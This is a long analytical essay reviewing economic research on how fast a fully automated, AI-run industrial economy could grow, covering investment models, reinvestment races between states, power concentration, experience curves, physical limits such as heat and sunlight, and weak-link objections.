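With *a* = 0.8 and a four-year wait, growth falls from 0.80 to 0.78 if the component makes up 0.1% of capital, to 0.70 at 1%, and to 0.49 at 10%. A rare machine therefore has little effect on steady growth, even if it is slow to make, while the same delay across a tenth of the capital stock cuts growth by about 40%. This supports Binder's view of chips, provided they stay a small share of capital and their makers can expand in time.

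Binder assumes full automation, so none of this applies if people still have to do some of the work. He narrows the requirement by arguing that growth depends on automating construction, machining and assembly, not on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. That is mostly right about hospitals and homes, but factories also buy legal, financial and administrative services. *The AI industrial explosion* includes those purchases in its main calculation and assumes that machines supply them.

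The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that automating all production would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did the research. They find that automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it unless production were automated too. Because their conclusion comes from growth theory rather than industrial accounts, it gives some independent support to Binder's premise about what would follow from full automation. It doesn't establish that full automation will happen. A commenter who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but revealed very little about how likely it was.

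## The first years after automation: investment, scarce machines and rival states

The growth rates in *The AI industrial explosion* apply to an economy that mostly makes machines, metal and buildings, whereas rich countries today mostly produce goods and services for consumers. If AI and robots could do every job tomorrow, investors would want far more machine tools than manufacturers now make, and restaurants, hospitals and clothes shops could do little to increase the supply.

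To reach the mix of industries that grows fastest, US machinery makers would have to expand 16-fold, or double four times, even if total output stayed the same. They would need machines, steel and electricity to do so. Makers of fabricated metal goods and electronics would have to expand about sixfold. Robots are even scarcer than these products.

### Getting more from human workers

Employers could use AI on the factory floor before they had enough robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that instructions from AI could double what each manual worker produces, better management could triple what firms produce, and people leaving office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Multiplied together, these gains would raise output 12-fold, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about tenfold. They think this could happen within a few years.

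The evidence for each number is thin. The estimate for individual workers relies on a study of mostly manual jobs, in which someone one standard deviation above average produces 1.2 times as much as the average worker. It assumes a bell curve and extends this to three standard deviations, roughly the best worker in 740, which gives 1.6 times. Another study gives 1.9. But some of the best workers are stronger or more practised than their colleagues, and advice through an earpiece won't make up for that. On a car line that moves at a fixed pace, a faster worker would often just wait for the next part.

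For firms, three studies imply that improving by two standard deviations would make a firm 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. Davidson and Hadshar limit the gain to two standard deviations because AI could not quickly give a badly run firm better equipment. However, the most productive firms probably also employ better workers, so multiplying the factor for firms by the factor for individuals counts some of the gain twice.

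They give no source for the doubling of the manual workforce, saying only that it "could easily be another 2X". Doubling the workforce in manufacturing, mining and construction would take about 800 million extra people. These workers would also need equipment. They could use existing machines at night, except in plants that already run around the clock.

Output would rise about 2.5-fold with the low ends of the ranges and no extra workers, and nearly 15-fold with the high ends and twice the workers. A tenfold rise seems most plausible for assembly and repair, where people do most of the work. It is much less plausible for steel or electricity, because good management can reduce waste but cannot make a furnace produce ten times as much.

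### How much investment it takes to start

Binder has a simple model of how an automated sector could grow up inside an ordinary economy. Investors spend a share *s* of GDP on automated factories every year, and those factories put everything they make into building more. Let *K* be the sector's capital, *g* its von Neumann growth rate and *Y* the output of the ordinary economy, which stays constant. Then

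d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*.

If the sector starts from nothing, the solution is

*K* = (*sY* / *g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1).

Let *k* be the capital-output ratio, the dollars of capital needed to produce one dollar of output a year. The economy's total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the ordinary one, which happens when *K* = *kY*. Solving for the time gives

*time to double* = ln(1 + *gk* / *s*) / *g*.

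For example, if *g* is 0.6, *k* is 3 and investors spend 13% of GDP, then *gk* / *s* is 13.8 and doubling takes ln(14.8) / 0.6 = 4.5 years.

| Share of GDP invested | Years to double if *g* = 0.3 | If *g* = 0.6 | If *g* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

These values are illustrative, but the middle column is close to Binder's own results of about five years at 13% and twelve at 0.1%. He treats 13% as a rough upper limit because the US now spends that share of its GDP on buildings and equipment, including housing. The rest of GDP is mostly consumer goods and services that an automated factory could not use.

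Investment affects the timeline only logarithmically, so cutting it to a tenth adds less than four years at a growth rate of 0.6. Halving the growth rate adds about ten years if investors spend only 0.1% of GDP.

The model also assumes that money can immediately buy the right equipment. A firm that builds houses can't immediately switch to making lathes. A small automated sector would also depend heavily on outside suppliers. In the United States, 0.1% of GDP is about $30 billion a year, roughly the cost of one module of a leading-edge chip fab.

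### Changing what the economy makes

To include these shortages, Binder modelled the change industry by industry, using the 2017 input-output tables condensed to 71 industries. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows. At each moment an imaginary planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to add more. The planner has to keep household consumption at today's level during the build-out. Machines do all the work, but production methods stay the same.

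Some industries take much longer to double than others. Machinery and metals take only months, because they are a small part of the economy and the planner can easily divert resources to them. Electricity and other utilities take longest, because they are already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Since every factory needs energy, Binder uses utilities to measure the growth of the whole economy.

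| Assumptions | Years until energy output is 2 times today's | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as they do now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at central prices, plants run as now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Same prices, plants run day and night | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

With plants running day and night, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the economy is growing at almost the maximum rate these methods allow. Binder's model projects about 20 million robots by the fourth year. He considers this broadly comparable with Denain and Rivière's estimates of robot production, allowing for a delay while the first robot factories open.

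Waiting for construction and spending more on consumption both delay the first doubling. The next table assumes that plants run day and night.

| Share of GDP invested | Average construction lag | First doubling, years | Further years to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 30% | None | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 | 3.2 |
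| 30% | One year | 6.7 | More than 3.3 |

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. That assumes a lot of saving compared with today, when private investment is only about 18% of US GDP. At 20%, energy output would take nearly six years to double even without lags. Investing more than about 70% of GDP would hardly help, because the machinery and metal industries could not expand any faster.

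A planner with a long horizon should first build the fastest-growing mix of industries, almost regardless of what the planner ultimately wants to produce. For example, a planner who wants as many shoes as possible in 20 years should switch to making shoes only near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, after a type of toll road, because a driver on a long journey does best to take the motorway until near the destination, even if reaching it requires a detour. The theorem doesn't apply over short horizons, so a government that expected a war next year would start making shells at once.

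The model calculates the fastest transition its assumptions allow, but no real economy has a planner who can see decades ahead. It also treats machinery as a single product, so a tractor factory can in effect switch to making lithography machines without delay. Both simplifications make the transition look faster than it would be. On the other hand, an economy that had bought robots for years before full automation would already have more of the right factories, and engineers would probably find better production methods along the way.

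### Why goods would get dearer first

In the first years, the prices of physical goods would rise as investors bid against each other and everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Binder expects idle factories to restart because their products would sell for more. More people might work in factories during the boom than before it. Demand for goods would take a long time to satisfy, since giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output.

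Prices would have to allocate resources in place of a central planner. A reader commenting on Forethought's podcast doubted that even superintelligent AI could replace prices entirely, because it might learn what it takes to make a chair but would find it much harder to learn how much each person wants one. That problem should matter less early in the build-out, when most of the extra output is steel, machines and power stations for other factories.

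Scrapping old buildings and equipment would help little. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, much of it in housing, shops, offices and hospitals. In Binder's model, the planner could demolish any of it and use the materials for new factories. Even if nothing was lost in the process, this brought the doubling of energy output forward by a few months at most. People are still using most of these assets, and spare houses are of little use for building a steelworks. Putting off purchases of cars, fridges and other durable goods had a negligible effect because these goods make up less than 2% of consumption.

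### Reinvestment races

Because growth compounds, a country that consumes less can quickly overtake its neighbours. *The AI industrial explosion* has an example with two countries of equal size that could each grow at 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything and grows at the full rate, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.4. After two years, the ratio of their outputs is

e^(0.8 × 2) / e^(0.4 × 2) = e^0.8 ≈ 2.2.

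No country could reinvest everything, since its people have to eat. If the thriftier country reinvested 80%, it would be 1.6 times as large as the other after two years.

In an interview with Forethought, Binder explains that competition makes restraint unstable. A government that wanted slow growth would have to accept that less cautious rivals would become much larger within a few years. Binder therefore expects both countries and companies to reinvest most of their output.

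But a country that only builds factories has no new weapons. Suppose its rival reinvests half its output and spends the other half on arms. After two years the rival has new arms worth about 1.5 times its original yearly output. If both countries then made only arms, the first country would need almost seven months to catch up. If it feared an attack during those months, it would have to invest less in growth from the start.

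### Could one state outgrow the rest?

If every country's output doubles once a year, a country with twice its neighbour's output keeps exactly that advantage. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if growth speeds up as economies get larger. If a country's growth rate is proportional to its output *Y*, then

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *cY*₀*t*),

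where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *c* is a constant. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and grows at an initial rate of 0.3 a year, while another starts with 40% and grows at 0.2.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 2 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 3 | 600 | 100 | 86% |

Four months later, the formula gives the larger bloc infinite output, so it can only apply for a limited period. But it shows how a lead could widen without armed conflict.

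Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow such a bloc, a country or alliance would need more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies already have. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose by the same factor, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States alone would have about 73%.

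No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would reduce its output. An American bloc without the Netherlands, for example, would have to work out how to build ASML's lithography machines. Forethought thinks a state might accept a temporary loss, perhaps even a two-thirds drop in output, if its rivals lost as much and it could recover within a few doublings. Expecting such a fast recovery is optimistic, given how long ASML's suppliers take to expand.

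Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. The leading country has to invent new technology, but others can copy it by buying a robot and taking it apart. The leader's AI companies would also want customers abroad, where most of the world's factories and manual workers are. An American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to ban many profitable sales. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest only through a concerted effort to keep its technology to itself, and that an alliance trying to exclude authoritarian rivals is most likely to make that effort.

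A comment on a repost of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that secrets would leak much less once AI systems did all the research, because human spies would have nobody to recruit. Even a small nation with a head start of months or years could therefore outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked or embargoed it. The argument is reasonable for research inside a data centre, but it doesn't apply to robots that a country has already sold. A small nation would also need imported chips and machine tools, so an embargo would be a serious threat.

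Members of a bloc that excluded half the world might also fear being excluded later themselves. If 51 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from splitting off.

A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of factories and equipment, and nine months before competitors catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, so the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake it in time. At one doubling a year, it would reach only $1.7 trillion. Forethought originally thought monthly doubling soon after AGI was unlikely, but later added a note calling it more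 plausible, because the company could start with the far more capable AI that a burst of software progress might produce.

Space might matter more later. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, so a state that claimed the rest could make a temporary lead permanent. A Forethought podcast (2026) discusses whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, but rivals could jam satellites or attack launch sites.

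### Whether authoritarian states would have an advantage

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that authoritarian states can reinvest more of their output. If so, one of them might win the industrial race even if another country develops AGI first, a possibility Davidson and MacAskill discuss in a podcast.

China is the obvious candidate. It invests about 40% of its GDP, roughly twice the American share, and makes more than half the world's steel, so its economy is already closer to the mix that would grow fastest. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) reports that China overtook France, Germany and Japan in the Global Innovation Index that year, and that Chinese companies are quickly closing the gap in industrial robotics. In a comment on *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder says he couldn't find reliable Chinese data but would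 expect somewhat faster growth there because Chinese production relies more on labour. Once machines can replace that labour cheaply, such an economy needs less capital per unit of output.

Binder's model roughly estimates that, with a half-year lag, a country that invests 50% of GDP would double its energy output one year sooner than a country that invests 30%, and quadruple it about two years sooner. A democracy that automated two years earlier could cancel out that advantage. Democracies can also redirect their economies when they feel threatened. In the Second World War, American output of fighter planes and tanks grew faster each year than Soviet tank output.

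Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Leading economies have recently taken about 30 years to double, so in that sense a country with twice the output is 30 years ahead. But this confuses the size of an economy with its level of technology. A state that built a second copy of every factory would make twice as many drones without making them any more advanced.

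### What rulers would no longer need

Binder compares a fully automated state, which would need neither taxpayers nor soldiers, to a state funded by oil, whose rulers don't need to tax their citizens and often ignore them. Engines replaced horses on farms and in cavalry, and Leontief expected something similar to happen to human workers.

Many economists reply that people would still find jobs, because even someone who is worse at everything can profitably do the work they are least bad at. In an interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist David Duvenaud agrees in principle, but thinks that hiring people might be more trouble than it was worth. He points out that few employers would want a 12-year-old, even for a dollar an hour.

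Trammell and Korinek find that full automation would sharply reduce labour's share of income, but wages could rise or fall. If output rose tenfold and labour's share dropped from 60% to 10%, workers would earn two-thirds more in total. Yet a general strike would disrupt much less of the economy than it would now, so workers could be richer but have less political power.

Manual workers' power might grow before it shrinks. While robots are scarce, factories and building sites would need more people, and a strike by electricians could delay the entire boom. Davidson and Hadshar think manual wages might rise during this period, but they are unsure because so many former office workers would be looking for the same jobs. Those few years could be workers' best opportunity to secure rights or a share in the machines.

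Others worry about how democracies would cope with the speed of change. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, considers growth of up to 30% a year with double-digit unemployment, and finds it unclear whether democratic institutions would survive. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a future in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very serious outcome, and thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

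Existing rulers might not keep control either. Duvenaud notes that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who had held absolute power became figureheads.

People can have political power without working or serving in the military. Pensioners do little paid work and don't fight, yet politicians in most democracies court them because they vote. Their votes protect them only as long as leaders respect elections, and leaders have sometimes had to do so because soldiers refused to fire on crowds. An army of robots would remove that check. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's sudden wealth. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so Norway's experience doesn't show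 what happens when a state can do without both.

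## How far growth could speed up, and where physics stops it

The forecasts of yearly doubling assume that robots take over factories designed for people and keep using the methods of 2017. Engineers with cheap robot labour would choose different methods. In the third part of *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder estimates how fast an automated economy could grow if engineers changed methods without inventing anything new. His central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

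### Gains that need no new technology

An industry without staff needs no offices, payroll departments or canteens. With plants running day and night, removing this overhead raises Binder's estimate of the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. He is most confident in this gain, though parts of it are guesses. For example, he takes a flat 10% off the cost of vehicles and factory buildings because they would no longer need driver's cabs or toilets.

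AI could also run every plant as well as the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder expects AI to close about a third of this gap, because the rest reflects pricing, location and errors in the data. This would raise growth only modestly, since much of the gain would come from saving labour, which robots would already have made cheap.

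Binder is less sure how much growth would gain from cheaper, shorter-lived equipment. As with his one-year solar panel, durability is worth little because an economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine. But foundations still have to bear their load and cables to carry their current. Binder had Claude estimate how far engineers could cut each type of equipment, and no measurements support those estimates.

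Factories could also use more labour and less machinery, because robots and computing would cost about 8% of today's wages. Binder warns against taking his estimates of this effect too seriously, because he applies measurements of how firms respond to small wage changes to a fall of more than 90%.

Historical data provide another way to estimate the last effect. Binder calculated how fast the US economy could have grown in various years if labour had cost nothing, and found that this rate has more than halved since 1947. Over that period manufacturers replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also increased the capital needed to produce each tonne of steel. An economy with cheap robots might grow faster using the older methods.

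To test this, he had a computer program choose the best production method for each of 97 products from the input-output tables of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. The program couldn't combine parts of methods from different decades within one industry. If it chose the 1972 method for smelting aluminium, for example, it also had to use the construction and legal services that went with that method in 1972. It took the methods for most heavy industrial goods from the oldest tables and for most machinery from the 1987 table.

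| Changes to production | Growth rate, per year | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|
| None, with plants running day and night | 0.68 | 12 |
| No offices or services for human staff | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| Also better management, short-lived equipment and more labour in place of machinery | 1.28–1.41 | 5.9–6.5 |
| No offices or staff services, and older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7.4 |
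| Older methods for all 97 goods, with better management and short-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 |

The 1.12 figure has the best support because it comes from comparing goods such as electricity and aluminium in physical units. The last row also relies on inflation-adjusted dollar values, which are a poor guide to whether a 1987 machine could do the job of a 2017 one.

All these rates assume that households consume nothing and that the economy runs on fossil fuels. In Binder's earlier results, consumption cut growth by 40–50%, which would lengthen the 4 to 8 months to roughly 7 to 17 months. By his figures, running the economy on today's solar panels would cut growth by more than half.

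### Why construction time takes over

Construction lags cost more as growth speeds up, because the rest of the economy keeps growing while materials sit in unfinished buildings. If the economy doubles every *T* months and materials wait *L* months, steel put into a new factory could have become

2^(*L*/*T*)

times as much steel elsewhere by the time the factory opens. With a six-month wait, that factor is 1.4 if the economy doubles once a year, 4 if it doubles every three months and 64 if it doubles every month.

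If construction still took six months, each machine would have to produce about 540 times as much new equipment a year to shorten the doubling time from a year to a month. If construction took only half a month, 12 times as much would be enough. Past a certain speed, then, shortening construction does far more to speed up growth than improving the machines.

Buildings account for most of the delay in Binder's model, but some equipment is also slow to make. Fabricating a large transformer takes about three months, and assembling an airframe takes 9–12 months. He assumes that AI could cut most factory production times to a third, but keeps curing times unchanged, such as the two weeks for precast concrete.

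### Experience curves

Growth much faster than Binder's range would require better technology. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. Engineers often predict how quickly a product will improve by using an experience curve, which shows how much unit cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy curve for robots, so they collected figures from elsewhere.

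| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 |

ARK Invest doesn't publish the data behind its figure. The figures for chips, agriculture and the whole economy come from a study that counted cumulative research spending instead of units produced, which probably explains why chips look exceptional. One reader objected that the cost of chips usually falls 20–30% with each doubling of units, so halving it would take two to three doublings. Davidson and Hadshar infer from the whole table that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

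If the number of robots initially doubles once a year and their cost halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on. The last two columns of the table add a fixed half-year construction lag but start from the same yearly doubling, so they show only how the lag slows later growth.

| Doublings | Robots at the end, relative to the start | Time per doubling, months | Years elapsed | Time per doubling with fixed lag, months | Years elapsed with fixed lag |
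|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 8 | 12 | 3.0 | 12 | 3.0 |
| 4–6 | 64 | 6 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| 7–9 | 512 | 3 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| 10–12 | 4,096 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| 13–15 | 32,768 | 0.75 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 7.6 |

Without a lag, the number of robots would become infinite after six years. If costs halve every *n* doublings and the first doubling takes *T* years, the formula breaks down after 2*nT* years. With *T* equal to one year, that is two years if *n* is 1 and ten years if *n* is 5. Some physical limit must stop the process earlier, and the fixed lag already slows the later doublings a great deal.

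If costs stopped falling, growth would continue at whatever speed it had reached. If they stopped after six doublings, robots would double every three months from then on. Without a lag, the first thousandfold expansion would take 5.5 years, compared with 5.4 years if costs kept falling and ten years if they never fell.

AI might also learn more than people do from each robot it builds. One participant in a discussion of the note guessed that superintelligent AI would learn ten times as much per unit. In the example, this one-off gain would be like starting with 3.3 doublings of experience, so each doubling would take a little under half as long. Another participant expected AI to halve costs after fewer doublings, which would make a much larger difference over time. If costs halved every 1.5 doublings instead of every three, they would fall to about 1/1,000 of their starting level after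 15 doublings, rather than 1/32.

Binder's historical result is a reason to doubt that lower costs always bring faster growth. American factories learned to make many goods more cheaply after 1947, but they did it by using more machinery and fewer workers, which lowered the maximum growth rate. For an automated economy, the useful experience curve would measure the equipment, energy and time needed to make more equipment. Engineers might cut these quickly once they had a reason to, but past prices are weak evidence of how quickly. Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that factories or infrastructure could improve more slowly than robots and limit overall growth.

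### A machine shop one-fifth the size

Smaller machines could multiply faster without any improvement in technology. A cutting tool moving at the same speed can finish a part one-fifth as long in a fifth of the time. For this reason, Freitas and Merkle expect a machine's copying time to shrink in proportion to its length. They also describe a proposal by the physicist Richard Feynman, in which a remotely controlled machine shop builds a quarter-size copy of itself, which then builds an even smaller one. Ten such steps would shrink a metre to a micrometre.

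Carl Feynman's *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024) proposes a more modest reduction. His "Autofac" is a metal shed a metre across containing a small two-armed robot, a mill, a lathe, a grinder and other tools. An AI in a distant data centre controls it. A full-size machine shop of this kind would weigh 6,250 kilograms, and the one-fifth-scale version weighs 50.

He estimates that one machinist would need about a year to build a copy of the full-size shop, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. The smaller scale divides the time by five. Working around the clock divides it by four, and he doubles the result because the robot would be clumsier than a person:

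1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks.

The same calculation for a full-size robot shop gives a doubling time of six months. In one year, the full-size shops could grow fourfold and the small ones about a thousandfold. Carl Feynman therefore thinks the best plan is to stay small for as long as possible, then have the small shops build larger ones.

A shop would take five weeks to copy itself if it received steel, electricity and a "starter pack" of about a kilogram of electronics and other parts from outside. Some of the plants that would supply these inputs work poorly at small scale. Molten steel loses heat too quickly in small batches, and Feynman guesses that a steel mill needs to melt at least a cubic metre at a time. One such mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs. Small machines also need motors that are larger relative to the machine's size.

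Each Autofac also uses 3 kilowatts continuously. For the power supply to double every five weeks too, generators would need less than about 53 days to produce as much energy as was used to make them. Today's solar panels and wind turbines usually take at least six months. Readers objected most strongly to the starter pack. It makes up only about 2% of the Autofac by weight, but one reader argued that the value of its parts, or the number of people needed to make them, would better measure the work left out. The estimate still supports the narrower claim that small machine tools could copy their own metal parts much faster than large ones.

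### Flies, rats and duckweed

Animals show that complicated things can multiply quickly. Davidson and Hadshar use animals with brains, rather than bacteria, to estimate how fast robots could multiply. At 29°C a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could therefore become about 200 in eight days, a doubling time of a little over a day. Rats can double in about six weeks. They conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks, and treat this as the maximum speed. A reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, since engineers have beaten animals at many other things.

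Another reader thought the comparison with animals was misleading because animals eat food that other organisms have already made. This reader estimated how long machines take to replace themselves from the energy they handle:

*time to replace its own mass* = energy needed to make a kilogram / power handled per kilogram.

One reader estimated that today's industry takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram to build and uses power at 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. At those rates, industry would need about four months to three years to reproduce its own mass, rather than the several months to a year that the reader inferred. Organisms need only about 1 megajoule per kilogram because they start with ready-made compounds such as amino acids. At 10 watts per kilogram, reproducing their own mass would take about 28 hours.

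Plants are a better comparison because they make their own food from sunlight. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, usually doubles in 1.3 to 4.5 days. But it takes its carbon from the air and its minerals from water, and it doesn't need a trunk or deep roots. A factory has to break up rock to get metal, which takes much more energy. Duckweed is therefore good evidence that a solar-powered system can double in days, but weaker evidence that one made of steel and silicon can.

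The same reader doubted that nanotechnology would avoid these limits. Microscopic machines can absorb materials and shed heat quickly when they are spread out, but once they pile up, their heat has to escape through the surface of the pile, as it would from one large machine. Each would also have to carry its own production equipment, which would have to survive the conditions of every job; a cell, for example, can't smelt steel at body temperature. Nanomachines that fed on plants and animals could grow quickly at first but would eventually run out of living matter and have to extract materials from rock.

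Other readers thought a superintelligent AI might develop nanotechnology in a laboratory within days and hardly need large robots. Nobody has built anything that would test this. Binder thinks the nanomachines' energy system would still take weeks to double if they had to store power overnight and send it long distances, because they would need batteries and conductors as heavy as those in any other energy system. He cannot rule out a doubling time of several days if they did everything locally.

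### Heat, land and sunlight

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that Earth could support 100 trillion robots. This assumes that robots could use 5% of the roughly 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight that reach the planet, and that each would need 100 watts, like a human body. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids existed when they wrote in 2025, so reaching 100 trillion would take about 30 doublings.

They calculate that by then experience curves would have cut the doubling time to a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the curve. No factory could copy itself in less than a second, so the fastest curve must stop holding long before then. Binder's plastic-film panels would deliver about 40 watts per square metre on average, or 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the land on Earth. The 100 trillion robots would need 10,000 terawatts, or five per cent of sunlight, so they would also need panels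 at sea or in space, or much more efficient ones.

Heat would become a problem earlier for an economy powered by nuclear fission or fusion, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Counting the heat that power stations waste, the world now uses about 18 terawatts, which is 0.035 watts for each square metre of the planet's surface. Climate scientists' central estimates imply that each additional watt per square metre eventually warms the planet by about 0.8°C. One degree of warming would therefore take about 1.3 watts per square metre, or 660 terawatts, and

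log₂(660 / 18) ≈ 5.2 doublings.

| Doublings of today's energy use | World power use, terawatts | Eventual warming from nuclear heat, °C | Share of land needed for Binder's panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.03 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 144 | 0.2 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 576 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 7 | 2,304 | 3.6 | 38% |
| 8 | 4,608 | 7 | 77% |

Davidson and Hadshar think world energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, or 10 to 13 doublings. On Earth, only solar power on an enormous scale could supply that much energy, because nuclear plants would make the planet unlivable before reaching that level. Output could double more times than energy use if machines became more efficient, though the best iron and aluminium plants have little room left to improve.

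Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. The difference depends on the ground the panels cover. Bright desert sand reflects about 35% of sunlight, while a dark panel might reflect 10%. Where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre, each square metre of panel would absorb about 50 watts more than the sand did and deliver 40 watts of electricity. A nuclear plant releases about 120 watts of heat for every 40 watts of electricity, so a solar farm of the same output would add less than half as much heat on bright sand, and even less on dark ground.

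At Binder's four to eight months per doubling, five doublings of energy use would take 20 to 40 months once the economy reached full speed.

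## Objections: tasks left to people, slow adoption and regulation

Growth at these speeds would require machines to do every job in the production loop, owners to keep expanding it and governments to let them, and critics doubt all three. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could raise world output by 30% a year. They thought regulation, slow automation, unreliable AI and shortages of land or energy were each unlikely to prevent this, but they put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at only about even.

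Objections that are each unlikely to be right can together raise serious doubt. If nine independent objections each had a 15% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 77%. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that this calculation overstates the risk, because several of the objections depend on the same uncertainty about how well more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

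In their own 2023 growth calculation, they estimated that enough computing to replace one worker would cost about $15,000, and found that growth would pass 30% a year if the economy saved at least 20% of its output. If replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the economy would have to save all its output to reach that rate. They left out the cost of robots. Binder's tables have since added robots and their supply chain. Jones and Tonetti have tried to measure how far the tasks left to people slowed past growth.

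### How weak links hold back growth

In Jones and Tonetti's model, output depends on many tasks. Either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, just as every car needs four wheels. At one or above, unlimited output of a single task could raise total output without limit. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3, so every task is a weak link, meaning that a shortage of it would limit total output however much of the other tasks was done.

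When a firm replaces a worker with a machine, it gains almost nothing at first, because it switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, since machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti write this as

*productivity growth* = baseline growth + machines' share of income × (yearly improvement of machines − yearly improvement of people).

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and equipment don't explain. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, this part was −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year.

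They then calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but their machines had kept improving. Machine tasks would have become so cheap that they made up almost none of total costs, and further improvements would have added little to growth. At least 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened. If this is right, better robots would do little for growth unless they also took over new tasks.

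The historical estimate is weak because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate the share of tasks firms had automated in each decade. The estimates were 33% for 1950 and 81% for 2023. If automation was actually half as fast as these figures imply, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The results have also changed between drafts. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti reported that essentially all the growth would have disappeared.

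Computers provide separate evidence for weak links. Chips now hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The price of computing has fallen faster than the amount people buy has risen, as one would expect if computing cannot replace most other inputs.

Jones and Tonetti also find that if AI did all office work, worth about a third of GDP, at unlimited speed and no cost, output would rise by only about 18%. This assumes the former office workers do nothing else. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and were as good at them as the people already there, the same formula gives a rise of about 48%. If those jobs also had twice as much equipment, output would be about 2.4 times as high. How much AI raises output before robots are ready therefore depends heavily on where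 the displaced workers go.

### If people keep one task in twenty

Binder answers the weak-link objection with the same movement of workers. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. This holds even if tasks must be done in fixed proportions.

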